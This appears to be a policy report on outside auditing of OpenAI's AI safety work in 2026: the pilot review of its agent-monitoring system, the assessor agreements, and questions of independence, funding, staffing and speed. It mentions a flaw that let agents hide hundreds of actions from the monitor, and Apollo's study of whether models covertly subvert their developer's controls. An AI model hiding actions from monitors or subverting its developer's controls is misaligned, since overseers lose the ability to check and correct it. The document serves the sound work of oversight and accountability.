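OpenAI has started to let outside researchers examine its internal systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the company's third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, which could confirm or add to evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI tried a broader review in July and August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and used computers that never left the premises.

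CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Repeated tests of a model's answers would probably not have uncovered that. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

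On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a longer programme.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff; two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
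| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access"; mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's part shows how an assessment can cover both the model and the organisation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three concern what particular models learned or did, so Apollo's conclusions will be much easier to reuse if its reports identify the model snapshots. The fourth depends on OpenAI's monitoring as well as the models.

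### Independence and payment

Critics say the November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

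OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. thezvi welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose such credible partners, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

The terms for Apollo's reports give readers some protection. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This improves on the summer pilot because readers will at least know that something is missing, but it doesn't help with problems that employees never had a chance to mention.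 An assessor in this position falls well short of AAL-4, since a company that selects the witnesses could still mislead the assessor.

Auditors also depend on developers for money. The laws in California and Illinois let developers pay their auditors but forbid payments that depend on the result. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did. Illinois also bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. An early draft of California's registration law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

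Donated resources can compromise an investigation. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator whose main tool comes from the company under investigation depends on that company's goodwill, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong.

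Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms. They would impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

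### Are there enough auditors, and are they fast enough?

Apollo's six people will spend four months on one group of questions at one company, which is two years of work for one person. If ten developers each needed three such assessments a year, the work would occupy 60 people full time. A large accounting firm could easily find that many staff, but METR and Redwood each sent only one researcher to the summer pilot.

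The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also short of time. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that such agents have much worse judgement than people. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often lacked key details or were wrong. Using AI to make up for a shortage of auditors therefore again requires showing that an AI system is reliable enough for the job.

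Compulsory audits should attract more people into auditing, and Illinois has given them until 2028 to prepare. But BSA, a software industry group, thinks a single-state framework for verifiers is premature. One worry is that developers would have to pay for nearly identical audits in several states. To limit this, California has told its agency to accept substantially similar audits where practicable, and Illinois lets developers satisfy its law by meeting federal requirements it has designated as equivalent.

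Speed may be harder to fix. At DeepSeek's former pace, two new models would arrive during a four-month assessment. The summer pilot covered OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers worked. When METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, OpenAI had told them that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The findings helped OpenAI repair its system, but outsiders who read the summary learned only about faults in the old version and had to rely on OpenAI's account of the new one.
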